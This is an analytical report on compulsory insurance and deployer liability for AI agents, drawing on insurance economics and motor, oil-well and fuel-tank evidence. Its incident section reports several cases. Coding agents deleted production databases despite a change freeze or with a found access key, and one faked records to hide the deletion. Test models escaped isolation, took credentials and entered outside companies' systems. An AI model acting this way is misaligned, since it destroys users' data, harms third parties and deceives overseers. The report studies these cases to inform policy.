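# Compulsory insurance and deployer liability for AI agents

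## The parties, the losses and how liability insurance works

Compulsory insurance for AI agents is a proposal to treat agents roughly as most countries treat cars. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and takes actions, such as sending messages, changing files or paying money, with little or no human approval of each step. Under the proposal, whoever puts an agent to work (the deployer) must carry liability insurance for harm the agent does to other people. The insurer compensates the victim before anyone settles which company was responsible, as the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already requires for self-driving cars. The insurer then recovers the money from the company that developed the agent or its underlying model, if that company was at fault or its product was defective.

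If insurers will sell the cover, a scheme like this should get more victims paid. It is harder to tell whether it would also make deployment safer, and many of the design choices depend on the answer.

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) argued that mandatory cover for AI developers or deployers could guarantee victims a minimum of financial protection, as mandatory motor cover does. Several of its authors work for Aioi Nissay Dowa, a Japanese insurer, and the report presents AI agents as a growth market for insurers, which may lose motor business to self-driving cars.

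### A refund agent that goes wrong

An online retailer wants to automate its refunds. (The example and its figures are invented.) It buys a refund agent from a small software firm, which built the agent on a language model rented from a large AI company. The retailer connects the agent to its order records and payment system, and lets it approve any refund below $500 without asking a person.

The AI company is the model developer and the software firm is the agent developer. The retailer is the deployer, because it chose the agent's task and permissions. Its customers are the people whom a mistake could hurt, and an insurer has sold it a liability policy. Real chains have much the same shape. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put the share of deployments that depend on just three model providers at over 80 percent. (The lead author's company sells insurance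 for agents, which is worth remembering wherever the report describes the need for it.)

One Friday the software firm ships an update that mixes up customer records. Over the weekend the agent pays $300,000 in refunds to people who were owed nothing. It also emails customers' bank details to strangers. Thieves use the details to take $1.2 million from 800 people, whose banks refuse to reimburse them. On Monday a clerk notices the refunds and switches the agent off.

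Without insurance, the 800 customers face a slow dispute over who is liable. The retailer blames the software firm, and the software firm blames the model or the retailer's settings. The customers cannot see the logs that would show who was at fault. Even if they win, the retailer may own little more than a website and some stock in a rented warehouse. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. The threat of damages only partly deters such a defendant.

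Under the proposal, the customers claim against the retailer's insurer, and the insurer pays. Its investigators then trace the fault to the update, and the software firm settles for $600,000. The model developer pays nothing, because its model worked as documented. When the retailer renews its policy, the insurer doubles the price unless a person checks every email that contains bank details. The retailer bears the $300,000 loss from mistaken refunds, because that was its own money and liability insurance covers only what a policyholder owes to others.

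### What the insurer sells

The price of the cover is the premium; suppose the retailer pays $20,000 a year. The deductible is the first slice of a loss, which the policyholder bears itself. The policy limit is the most that the insurer will pay. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, combine the last two in one expression. For a loss of size S, a deductible D and a limit C, the insurer pays:

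min(max(S − D, 0), C)

Suppose the retailer's policy has a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $1 million. Subtracting the deductible from the customers' $1.2 million leaves $1.15 million, of which the insurer pays $1 million. The retailer still owes its customers $200,000, which is the deductible plus the $150,000 above the limit. If the retailer goes bankrupt, they may never receive that money. A statute that requires insurance but sets a low minimum limit would leave victims of the worst accidents at risk of not being paid in full.

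An exclusion is a term that removes a kind of loss from cover. Trout and colleagues report that insurers have begun adding AI exclusions to their policies. Reinsurance is insurance that an insurer buys so that one very bad year does not ruin it. Subrogation is an insurer's right to recover what it has paid on a claim from another party responsible for the loss. The retailer's insurer used this right against the software firm.

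Every insurer faces two problems, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard means that people take less care when someone else pays for the loss. A retailer with full cover, for example, has less reason to test its agent before a busy weekend. Insurers use deductibles and raise prices after a claim partly to give customers a reason to take care. Adverse selection arises when an insurer cannot tell careful customers from careless ones and charges them all the same price. Careful customers then pay too much for the risk they pose and drop out, so the average claim rises. A legal duty to insure keeps careful firms in the pool, but if all firms are charged the same price, the careful ones subsidize the careless.

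### What the law makes the deployer pay

A liability insurer pays what its policyholder legally owes, so the value of the cover to a victim depends on tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongs other than breach of contract. Weil and colleagues describe the main grounds for liability in the United States. One is negligence, under which a person who fails to take reasonable care must pay for the foreseeable harm that results. A retailer that never tested its refund agent might well be negligent, but one that tested it properly would owe its customers nothing under negligence alone, even if the agent still caused them losses.

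Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. American law applies it to commercial sellers of defective products, and to anyone who carries on an unusual activity that is highly dangerous even when done carefully. Employers are also liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend that doctrine to AI agents. A Canadian tribunal has already made Air Canada honour a refund policy that its chatbot invented.

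It is still unclear how American courts will divide responsibility for agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for the damage or how careful developers have to be, at a time when senior figures around the Trump administration prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. Responsibility is also harder to divide because developers and users both shape what a model does. If insurers had to pay first, victims would not have to wait for this to be resolved, but insurers would have to price policies without knowing how much of each claim they could later recover.

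The kind of loss matters as much as the standard of care. Pure economic loss is money lost without any personal injury or property damage, such as sales lost because of a false report. Courts in the United States and England readily hear negligence claims for injury and property damage, but they generally refuse them for pure economic loss unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the claimant. One reason is that a single careless act can cause financial loss to an unlimited number of people. The retailer's customers are in a better position than most because they have a contract with the retailer and may have a claim under data-protection law. A stranger who lost money through the same error might have no claim.

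This is a bigger difficulty for agents than for cars, which mostly cause injury and property damage. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers' current exposure to agents comes mainly from policies that cover pure economic loss. They expect it to spread quickly to property damage, environmental harm and bodily injury as agents move into vehicles, buildings and factories, and they cite the wrongful death suits over AI systems in 2025 and 2026 as a sign that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. For now, though, a statute that copied motor law and covered only injury and property damage would miss most of the exposure. Even a statute that covered all of the deployer's liability would pay victims nothing where a court finds the deployer not liable. Legislators who want these victims compensated will have to change the liability rule as well as the insurance rule.

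### The record so far

The public record of losses is short, and a good part of it concerns systems that were not agents or were still under test.

Deleted databases are the clearest cases involving agents in ordinary use. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, despite instructions to freeze all changes. It also produced about 4,000 fake records, which Trout and colleagues describe as an attempt to cover up the deletion. In April 2026, a startup called PocketOS lost its production database to a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports that the agent found an access key in the company's code during a routine task, used it to reach the database, and deleted both the data and the backups. Smith and Mallett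 (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, both give the time as nine seconds.

In both cases, the loser was the agent's own user, which had a contract with the agent's supplier. Such a contract may offer little protection after an accident, because providers often disclaim consequential damages (the further losses that flow from a fault). As Xu and colleagues observe, this leaves users to absorb those losses. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 broadly similar cases, in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells AI security products and gains from concern about the problem. A larger problem with the count is that nobody can turn it into a rate of loss without knowing how many agents were running.

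False statements by AI search tools have hurt a different set of people and businesses. Wolf River Electric, an American solar installer, says it lost $24 million in sales in 2024 because of false search results. According to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025), an AI summary said that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River sued Google for $110 million. In Germany, Google's summaries falsely linked two local publishers to scams, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). The Munich court held Google liable, and *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reported on June 12 that the company would appeal. Six weeks later, a court ordered Google to defend a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered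 to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). That ruling lets the case proceed but does not decide who wins.

These claimants were the subjects of the statements, and their claims do not depend on a contract with Google. Wolf River and Starbuck sue for defamation, one of the few torts that let a stranger recover money for harm to reputation without physical damage. But a search summary only publishes text, so it falls outside the definition of an agent. Google also built and runs the system, and can afford to pay. The cases show how much a stranger can lose, at least on the claimant's own figures. They are weak evidence for compulsory insurance, because its main purpose is to cover claims that defendants cannot pay.

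The closest examples of the victims the scheme is meant to protect come from security tests that AI companies ran in the summer of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Reuters reported that the agent had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI's continuing review found four compromised accounts at four outside services, according to *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a note for businesses by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

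Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. At one organisation, a model reached several hundred rows of production data. At another, a security company, a model took credentials and used them to gain further access. A fourth incident, which the review had missed, became public on September 9 (KSL, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*).

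The organisations had no part in the tests, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a contract protected any of them against this risk. The first two that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusion. Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, but OpenAI took about a week to trace the activity to its own testing. Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both matters the company that caused the harm held the evidence. A rule that makes the insurer pay promptly is of little use to a company that does not know it has a claim, so a scheme for agents would need duties to keep logs and notify victims. Motor law could largely do without such duties because the victim of a road accident can usually see the other car.

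The incidents are limited evidence about ordinary deployment, because Anthropic ran its tests without the safeguards on its released products and states that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. It did not quantify the damage. The incidents establish that an agent can harm a stranger, but they are very little evidence of how often a retailer's refund agent would do so. They also raise a drafting problem, because a company that tests an agent sets its task and permissions and is therefore a deployer under the definition used here. It would need the cover unless the statute exempted testing.

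### Whose losses the cover would reach

In insurance, a first-party loss is damage to the policyholder's own money, data or operations. A third-party loss is harm to a customer, a business partner or a member of the public for which the policyholder is liable. Businesses that use agents may want cover for both, but the proposal would require them to buy only liability cover. That would not cover the loss of PocketOS's own data or the retailer's $300,000 in mistaken refunds. A compulsory policy would therefore have paid the deployer nothing for some of the best-documented failures of agents in ordinary use.

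There is a fair reason to leave the deployer's own losses out of compulsory insurance: the deployer chose the agent, decided what it could access, and can choose whether to insure itself, while the other people harmed made none of these choices. A single accident can cause losses to both the deployer and others. If a firm's agent deletes a database of client records, the firm loses its own asset and may also owe the clients compensation for their losses. Only the clients' claims would go to the liability insurer.

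The distinction limits what an insurer can learn from the deletions, which are mostly cases of agents harming the businesses that use them. A deployer already has good reason to prevent its own losses, so compulsory insurance can improve care most where the harm falls on someone else. The retailer's clerk spotted the missing $300,000 on the first working day, but the leaked bank details might have gone unnoticed until the customers began to complain.

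## Deciding whether insurance should be compulsory

Many businesses buy liability insurance although no law requires it. A legislator who wants to compel the rest needs a reason to think that their lack of cover does harm. Economists point to judgment-proof firms, which have too few assets to pay for all the damage they might cause. These firms therefore have less reason to prevent damage and little reason to insure against it. But the same theory describes conditions in which compulsory insurance makes firms more careless, so the case for it depends on facts about the industry.

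### A firm with little to lose

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out the theory that later work builds on. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 just like a liability of $30,000, because either one takes everything. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reduced the choice to one line. Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, H the harm an accident would do, and A the firm's assets. A firm that must pay for any harm it causes picks x to minimise:

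x + p(x) · min(A, H)

If a firm spends x on care, the expected cost to society is x + p(x) · H, where p(x) is the probability of harm and H is the size of the harm. The firm's own expected cost is the same if its assets, A, can cover the whole harm. When A is smaller than H, each dollar spent on care saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm spends too little.

Suppose a company manages apartment blocks and lets an AI agent run the boilers, locks and fire alarms. The company has $1 million in assets. A serious mistake would do $20 million of harm, and the chance of one is 2 percent a year. For $50,000 a year, an engineer could approve every change to a safety setting, which would cut the chance to 1 percent. This would save society an average of $200,000 a year, which is 1 percent of $20 million, so the company ought to hire the engineer. But the company can lose only its $1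 million in assets, so it would save just 1 percent of that, or $10,000 a year, and it doesn't hire one. It would need $5 million in assets before the engineer was worth the money.

Low assets also distort the company's decision about whether to use the agent. Without the engineer, the expected harm is $400,000 a year, but the company's expected liability is only $20,000. If the agent saves $150,000 in wages, the company profits from running it, while the tenants bear a risk that costs far more than the agent saves. Even with the engineer, the cost to society would be $250,000 a year, which is more than the savings, so the agent should not run.

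These calculations assume strict liability. Under negligence, the incentive to take care is stronger, as Shavell showed in the 1986 paper, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability. If the courts regard the engineer as part of proper care, hiring one removes the company's entire $20,000 of expected liability. That saving is still too small to justify the hire for this company, but a company with $2.5 million would now hire the engineer. But a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may run an agent whose remaining risk outweighs its value. Insurance does not correct this, because the insurer owes nothing either.

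The company is unlikely to solve the problem by buying insurance voluntarily. With the engineer in place, a fair premium for $20 million of cover would be $200,000, and 95 percent of that would pay for losses the company could not have paid itself. Shavell found that a firm with assets below a certain level buys no cover at all, even if it dislikes risk. This result assumes an accident of one fixed size. A real firm faces losses of many sizes and may well buy a modest policy, but it has little reason to insure against the largest losses.

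A duty to carry $20 million of cover gives the company a reason to hire the engineer, provided that the premium reflects the safeguard. The premium would be $400,000 without the engineer and $200,000 with one. Because the company now bears the full cost of the agent, it would also switch off an agent worth only $150,000. A low compulsory limit achieves much less. The company's incentive depends on its cover plus the assets it has left after paying the premium, and this total must reach $5 million before a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth $50,000. For this company, that requires a policy limit of about $4.1 million. A statutory minimum of $1 million would not lead it to hire the engineer, even though that limit might seem generous for a business of its size.

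The formula leaves out some of the losses that make real firms careful. When a company fails, its owners lose future profits and its managers lose their jobs and reputations. The prospect of these losses encourages care much as extra assets would, so the problem is probably milder in an established, profitable business than its balance sheet suggests. It is worse in a company that its owners set up to hold the risk and little else.

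### When compulsion makes firms less careful

If the insurer cannot tell whether an engineer is checking anything, it charges $400,000 either way. Because the policy pays for the whole accident, the company has nothing at stake, and even the $10,000 incentive disappears. In the 1986 model, a duty to buy full cover from insurers who cannot observe care leads firms to take no care at all. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. With its own $200 million at risk, the utility might have paid for better training and more frequent inspections, but it may not do so once it has full cover at a fixed price.

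The property manager was never going to hire the engineer, so losing its $10,000 incentive makes no difference there, but it does matter for precautions that cost a few thousand dollars, such as regular tests of an off switch. Firms of middling wealth are a bigger worry. A company with $8 million in assets has an $80,000 incentive to hire the engineer and would do so unprompted, but full cover at a flat price would remove that incentive. Shavell found a less damaging rule in most of the statutes examined for the 2005 paper. It lets a firm count its own assets towards the required sum and insure only the shortfall, so the $8 million company would buy roughly $12 million of cover and keep most of its own money at risk.

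Partial cover weakens the incentive to reduce risk but doesn't remove it. If the property manager had a $10 million limit and paid a flat $200,000 premium, it would still lose its remaining $800,000 in a $20 million accident, so halving the risk would be worth $8,000 to it instead of $10,000. A deductible cannot raise that value above $10,000, because the company cannot pay a deductible larger than its assets.

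Even if the insurer cannot observe how careful the company is, the company will still switch off an agent worth $150,000 if the premium is $400,000. Compulsory insurance could therefore reduce the number of dangerous deployments while making the remaining deployers more careless. Which effect is larger cannot be determined from the theory alone, so economists have looked at evidence from motor insurance.

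### Minimum assets, bonds and other security

A legislator who doubts that insurers can observe how much care deployers take could instead require every deployer to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell compared the two policies in 2005 and found that the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care. Insurance makes poorer firms face more of the cost of their accidents, while an asset requirement alone does not change how much care the firms that meet it take. When insurers cannot observe care, either policy may be better.

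One of the paper's examples shows how an asset minimum can work better than compulsory insurance. Harm is 100, and a precaution costing 2.49 cuts its probability from 15 to 10 percent. People with assets of 50 take the precaution because it reduces their expected liability by 2.50, while people with assets of 20 do not, because it reduces theirs by only 1. An asset minimum of 50 excludes the poorer group without affecting the richer one. An insurance requirement high enough to deter the poorer group would also force the richer group to buy cover, and the premium would leave them with too little at stake to take the precaution. The margin between 2.50 and 2.49 is tiny, so the example shows only that this can happen.

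Asset minimums also exclude firms that ought to operate. A minimum of $5 million would get the engineer hired, but every property manager with less would have to switch off its agent, even if the agent is worth far more than the $250,000 it costs society. A $200,000 premium would exclude fewer of them, although insurers charge more than the expected loss to cover their costs. Owners can also move assets out of a court's reach.

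The answer changes again if care affects the size of an accident and not its probability. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reworked the model on that assumption and showed that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties could be the best policy. The property manager, for example, would save nothing by adopting a control that cut the harm from $20 million to $5 million, since either sum would bankrupt it. Many of the obvious controls on AI agents work by reducing the size of an accident. Payment caps and narrow access rights limit how much an agent can do before someone notices, but a firm with few assets has hardly any financial reason to adopt them for other people's benefit.

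A statute can also accept several kinds of security. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, criticised a European Parliament resolution that would have required operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance and offered no alternative. They argue that if the law accepts only insurance, insurers become the licensing authority for AI, because any application that insurers refuse to cover has to stop. They would also accept bank guarantees, bonds, self-insurance by firms with enough money, and pools in which operators share losses and monitor one another. As an example of self-insurance, BP had no insurance cover for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and paid enormous sums from its own resources. Shipowners have long used pools, in the form of mutual clubs, to cover oil pollution.

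This flexibility would be useful for AI agents, because insurers have little loss data on them and may charge too much or refuse cover. A large bank can show that it has the money to pay claims, but a small retailer that had to deposit $1 million in cash would probably give up its agent. Small firms will therefore in practice have to buy insurance, and Faure and Li would impose that duty only once enough cover is on sale.

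### Evidence from oil wells and fuel tanks

Texas provides the most detailed test of the theory. When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator must plug it to keep pollution out of the groundwater. A small operator could avoid the bill by going bankrupt and leaving an "orphan" well to the state. In 2001 the legislature required operators to provide financial security. The Railroad Commission of Texas' *P-5 Financial Assurance Instructions* list a bond, a letter of credit and a cash deposit as the accepted forms. With a bond, a surety company promises to pay if the operator does not meet its obligations. Surety companies base the bond's price on the operator's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

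*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used the rule's staggered introduction to measure its effects. From March 2002, each operator had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal, in a month assigned by the regulator, so for a year some firms were under the rule while similar firms were not. The rule pushed out small firms in particular. According to the paper's online appendix, the share of firms leaving the industry rose from 16.5 percent in 2001 to 28.3 percent in 2002 among the smallest fifth, but stayed at about 7 percent among the largest fifth. Among firms that left, the number of orphan wells per lease fell by 65 percent. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter, and well blowouts by 69 percent.

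The figure for blowouts is the least certain. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so he compared the whole state before and after the law. Using Louisiana as a comparison group gives a fall of 51 percent, but the Louisiana data are sparse. The results for exits and orphan wells are better supported, because the comparison with Louisiana gives similar answers and the other rules that Texas changed in those years were mostly procedural.

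Much of the improvement came from a change in who was drilling. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and the American Economic Association notes that the small drillers with the worst records left the industry. This fits the prediction that judgment-proof firms do too much of a risky activity, but it is weaker evidence that security makes a given firm more careful. A similar rule for AI agents might work mainly by making some small businesses stop using them, and whether that was a gain would depend on how useful their agents had been.

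Later events in the oil industry show how such a duty can become less effective. Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, compared 13 states and found that in 11 of them the required bonds did not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, reported that the state's bill had reached a record $202 million, partly because the wells are deeper and costs have risen. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023 and found that low-value wells tend to pass to low-value firms, which are less likely to plug them. A deployer could similarly put its riskiest agent into a subsidiary with no assets. If the required sum stayed fixed while agents gained wider permissions, it would become too small, as the Texas bonds did.

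Petrol stations are a closer match for the risk of a sudden accident. Their underground tanks leak, and a small station may be unable to pay for the clean-up. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) compared compulsory insurance with fines after a leak and with direct safety rules. Fines failed because small owners could declare bankruptcy, and safety rules failed because owners ignored them and regulators could not monitor every station. The study found that insurance reduced toxic releases. Under an insurance mandate, the regulator only has to confirm that each station has a policy.

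The best numbers come from Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, which studied a change in who provided the cover. One state closed its public clean-up fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance. Leaks fell by more than 20 percent, or over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years. *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*, published by the Cato Institute, which favours private markets over government programmes, identifies the state as Michigan and values the saving at about $400 million, at $125,000 per clean-up. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they failed.

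Michigan's owners had cover before and after the change, so the study tests pricing by risk and has little bearing on compulsion. It is still the best evidence here that insurers can observe care and set premiums accordingly, which the theory depends on. But a tank is a physical object, and Shavell expected insurers to do well where safety means installing a device they can verify, and badly where it depends on how people behave. With AI agents, an insurer could probably verify a payment cap, but would have more trouble telling whether the engineer reads each request before approving it.

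### Which deployers cannot pay, and for what

Faure and Li would make financial security compulsory only where an activity could cause serious damage and the liable party could become insolvent. They point out that European AI law uses "high risk" in a different sense. The law as then proposed classed recruitment software as high-risk because it threatens people's dignity and opportunities, but they doubt that it would bankrupt anyone. That may be too optimistic, since an agent that rejected thousands of applicants on the same unlawful ground could attract thousands of claims. A statute that used the high-risk list to decide who needs security would include some firms that could easily pay claims and exempt some that could not.

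They also ask for evidence before any duty applies. There is little in the public record so far, but a legislator need not wait for bankruptcies. Whoever designs the duty can compare the largest claim an agent could plausibly cause, given its permissions, with the money available to pay it, counting existing insurance only if the policy has no AI exclusion. The figures in this table are invented.

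| Deployer and agent | Largest plausible claim | Assets and existing cover | Judgment-proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small retailer; refund agent that can read bank details | $1.2 million | $300,000 | Yes |
| Same retailer; same agent without access to bank details | $50,000 | $300,000 | No |
| Property manager; agent that controls fire alarms | $20 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Large bank; payments agent | $200 million | $10 billion | No |

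The case for compulsory insurance also depends on who would be hurt. Shavell argued that financial security requirements tend to do more harm than good when a firm's victims are its own customers, because customers who know the risk will pay less or go elsewhere. That may hold for a company that audits a supplier before signing a contract. The argument is weak for shoppers, who do not know what a retailer's refund agent can read. It does not apply to strangers, such as a neighbour in a burning building. A few harms would exceed the means of any company or insurer, and compulsory insurance alone cannot secure payment for those.

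The test works badly if a regulator has to apply it firm by firm, because assets change and owners can hide them. A simpler rule would base the duty on what an agent can do, such as control safety equipment or read other people's bank details, and exempt deployers that prove they can pay. The retailer could then avoid the duty by cutting off its agent's access to bank details, which might well cost less than a year's premium.

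## What motor insurance did for driving and for car design

Supporters of the proposal often point to how much safer cars have become. Insurance could have contributed by changing how people drive, and insurers by changing how manufacturers build cars. A deployer is roughly like the driver, since it decides what the agent does each day, and the developer is like the car maker. Compulsory cover seems to have done little to improve driving and may have made it slightly worse. Insurers did help to make cars safer, but mostly through research, ratings and a lawsuit, none of which required insurance to be compulsory.

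### Why governments made cover compulsory

In 1927 Massachusetts became the first American state to require motor insurance. Britain followed with the Road Traffic Act 1930, which required drivers to insure against liability for killing or injuring other people. The main purpose was to compensate the victims of drivers who could not pay damages. Some reformers also hoped to prevent accidents. Edison Bowers, who edited a collection of articles on the subject in 1929, predicted that within a decade or two most states would pass laws to support victims and, as far as possible, prevent accidents.

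The US states took much longer to make insurance compulsory. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, counted 22 states with compulsory insurance by 1975 and 45 by 1997. On average, about 13 percent of drivers were uninsured, and the laws lowered that share by only 2.4 percentage points. It fell by another 1.7 points where owners also had to prove they were insured when they registered a car. Colorado and South Carolina had required insurance since 1974, yet an estimated 30 percent of their drivers had none in 1997. Many countries run special funds for the victims of uninsured drivers.

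### What insurance did to driving

Cohen and Dehejia looked for moral hazard among drivers in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They used compulsory insurance laws as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes how many drivers are insured but affects traffic deaths in no other way. They needed one because dangerous roads may themselves lead people to buy insurance, which would distort a simple comparison of death rates with the number of uninsured drivers. If deaths rise when a law leads more drivers to buy insurance, the insurance is the likely cause. They estimated that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by about 2 percent.

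This result is less secure than it looks. It implies that a law that cut uninsured driving by 2.4 percentage points should have raised deaths by about 5 percent, but when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, their estimate was close to zero. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law. This may be true, but more careful driving would lower both estimates, so it cannot explain why they differ. The two estimates also cover different years, because the figures on uninsured drivers begin only in 1976, and the result may well depend on the period chosen.

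Two other results in the paper support the same conclusion. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at a four-year window around each law, the estimated effect of insurance shrank by almost four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. They attributed this to the smaller sample, but the margin of error hardly changed. They also found fewer deaths in states that checked drivers' insurance at registration or after an accident. Checks at registration increased the number of insured drivers, so if moral hazard were the only effect, deaths should have risen. An earlier study by Derrig and colleagues found no significant effect of compulsory insurance on deaths.

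The amount of cover the law requires may matter as well. Economists have compared 48 states between 1982 and 2006, when ten of them raised the minimum cover that drivers had to buy. Traffic deaths fell in most states, but they fell less in those ten. After adjustments for income, alcohol, weather and other traffic laws, a 10 percent higher minimum was associated with about 1 percent more deaths. The effect is surprisingly large given that only about a fifth of drivers carry the minimum. If those drivers cause a fifth of the deaths, they would have to cause 5 percent more deaths to raise the total by 1 percent. Still, Shavell's model predicts an effect in this direction when insurers cannot see how much care a customer takes.

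The evidence for moral hazard is stronger where drivers did not choose their own cover. Weisburd's *Identifying Moral Hazard in Car Insurance Contracts* (2015) used data from Israel, where employers decided how much cover some drivers had. Drivers were 1.7 percentage points, or about 10 percent, more likely to have an accident when it cost them $100 less. This is a good argument for keeping deductibles in any compulsory policy, at least for deployers that can afford them.

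Insured drivers also have reason to be careful because a crash could kill them. A company whose agent emails bank details to thieves faces no comparable danger. Moral hazard could therefore be worse among deployers than among motorists, although a company may worry more than a motorist about losing customers.

### When the law removes liability as well

In the 1970s, sixteen American states adopted no-fault insurance. Under these laws, injured drivers claim from their own insurers, whoever caused the accident, and can sue the other driver only if the injury is serious enough. Victims get paid faster and with less legal expense, but careless drivers escape liability for many of the injuries they cause.

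Cohen and Dehejia estimated that no-fault raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent, or 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year. That count appears to be 6 percent of all American traffic deaths, as if every state had adopted no-fault, so the true toll in the states that did would be much smaller. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulated the working paper, also published a summary for general readers, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), that gives different figures of about 10 percent and 5,160 to 6,450 lives. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, since 10 percent of some 40,000 deaths is about 4,000. The summary doesn't explain why it differs from the paper, and it may have drawn on another draft. The 6 percent estimate is the better one to use because it appears in both the working paper, which came out seven months before the summary, and the article Cohen and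 Dehejia published in 2004.

Other researchers disagree about whether the effect exists. In 1982, Landes reported more deaths under no-fault. Zador and Lund reran her analysis four years later with more data and found the opposite, and Kochanowski and Young found no significant effect. A study of accident trends from 1967 to 1989 also found no sign that the laws had increased fatal accidents.

States that adopted no-fault are hard to compare with the others because they were different to begin with. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) tried to correct for this with data from 1982 to 1994. No-fault states had fewer fatal accidents in the raw figures, but the other states had more speeding, more drinking and more driving on dangerous rural roads. States may also have adopted no-fault because their accident rates were already high. After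 adjusting for these differences, the study estimated that fatality rates were 5.5 to 9.9 percent higher under no-fault, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

The proposal for AI agents would not copy no-fault motor law, because the deployer would stay liable and the insurer could raise its premium after a claim. The no-fault studies are a warning about schemes that pay victims without charging anyone for the harm. Cummins and his colleagues thought states could keep no-fault if insurers charged drivers with bad records much higher premiums, which insurers call experience rating. Experience rating works slowly, because most drivers go years without an accident. Some insurers have since started to monitor driving directly.

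### Prices that follow observed driving

Jin and Vasserman, in *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), studied a large American car insurer's programme that let customers have their driving tracked for a short period in return for a possible discount on later premiums. Those who joined became about 30 percent safer while they were being monitored. This result is much clearer than any of the findings on compulsion, and it is in the opposite direction.

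The people who joined were also safer drivers to begin with, so an insurer that only compared the claims of monitored and unmonitored customers would overestimate the programme's effect. If, to use invented figures, monitored drivers make 4 claims per hundred and unmonitored drivers make 8, monitoring appears to halve claims. But if the volunteers would have made 6 without monitoring, it prevented only two claims per hundred, and the rest of the difference reflects who volunteered. Jin and Vasserman dealt with this by comparing the same drivers' claims during and after the monitored period.

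*Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2019) used sensor records from another American insurer's programme, which gave drivers feedback as well as discounts. After six months, customers braked hard 21 percent less often each day but did not drive significantly fewer miles. Hard braking is only a rough guide to accidents, and there are no sensor records of how customers drove before they joined.

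Neither study shows what compulsory monitoring would do. Drivers who refuse to be tracked may have more room to improve, or they may care less about a discount. The same uncertainty would apply to deployers. A retailer that offers its insurer the full logs of its refund agent has probably already tested the agent, while one that hasn't tested its agent may prefer to pay a higher premium rather than share them.

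Drivers were safer while they were monitored, so an insurer that inspects an agent only once, when it sells the policy, should not expect the same benefit for the rest of the year. Insurers of agents can, however, have more complete records than motor insurers. A sensor in a car records speed and braking but not whether the driver was looking at a phone, whereas an agent's logs can show every payment it made and every file it opened, if the deployer keeps them and shares them with the insurer.

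### How insurers reached the car makers

Motor insurers sell policies to drivers, so they have no contract with manufacturers that would let them require a stronger roof. They can charge more to insure a dangerous model, but a small difference in premium may not change which car people buy, so insurers needed other ways to influence design.

In 1959, when at most three states had compulsory motor insurance, American insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body they still fund. The institute at first supported other organisations' road safety work. A decade later it began its own research under William Haddon, a doctor who had run the first federal road safety agency. Haddon treated crashes as a public health problem. He argued that drivers would keep making mistakes, but that engineers could stop many of those mistakes from killing anyone.

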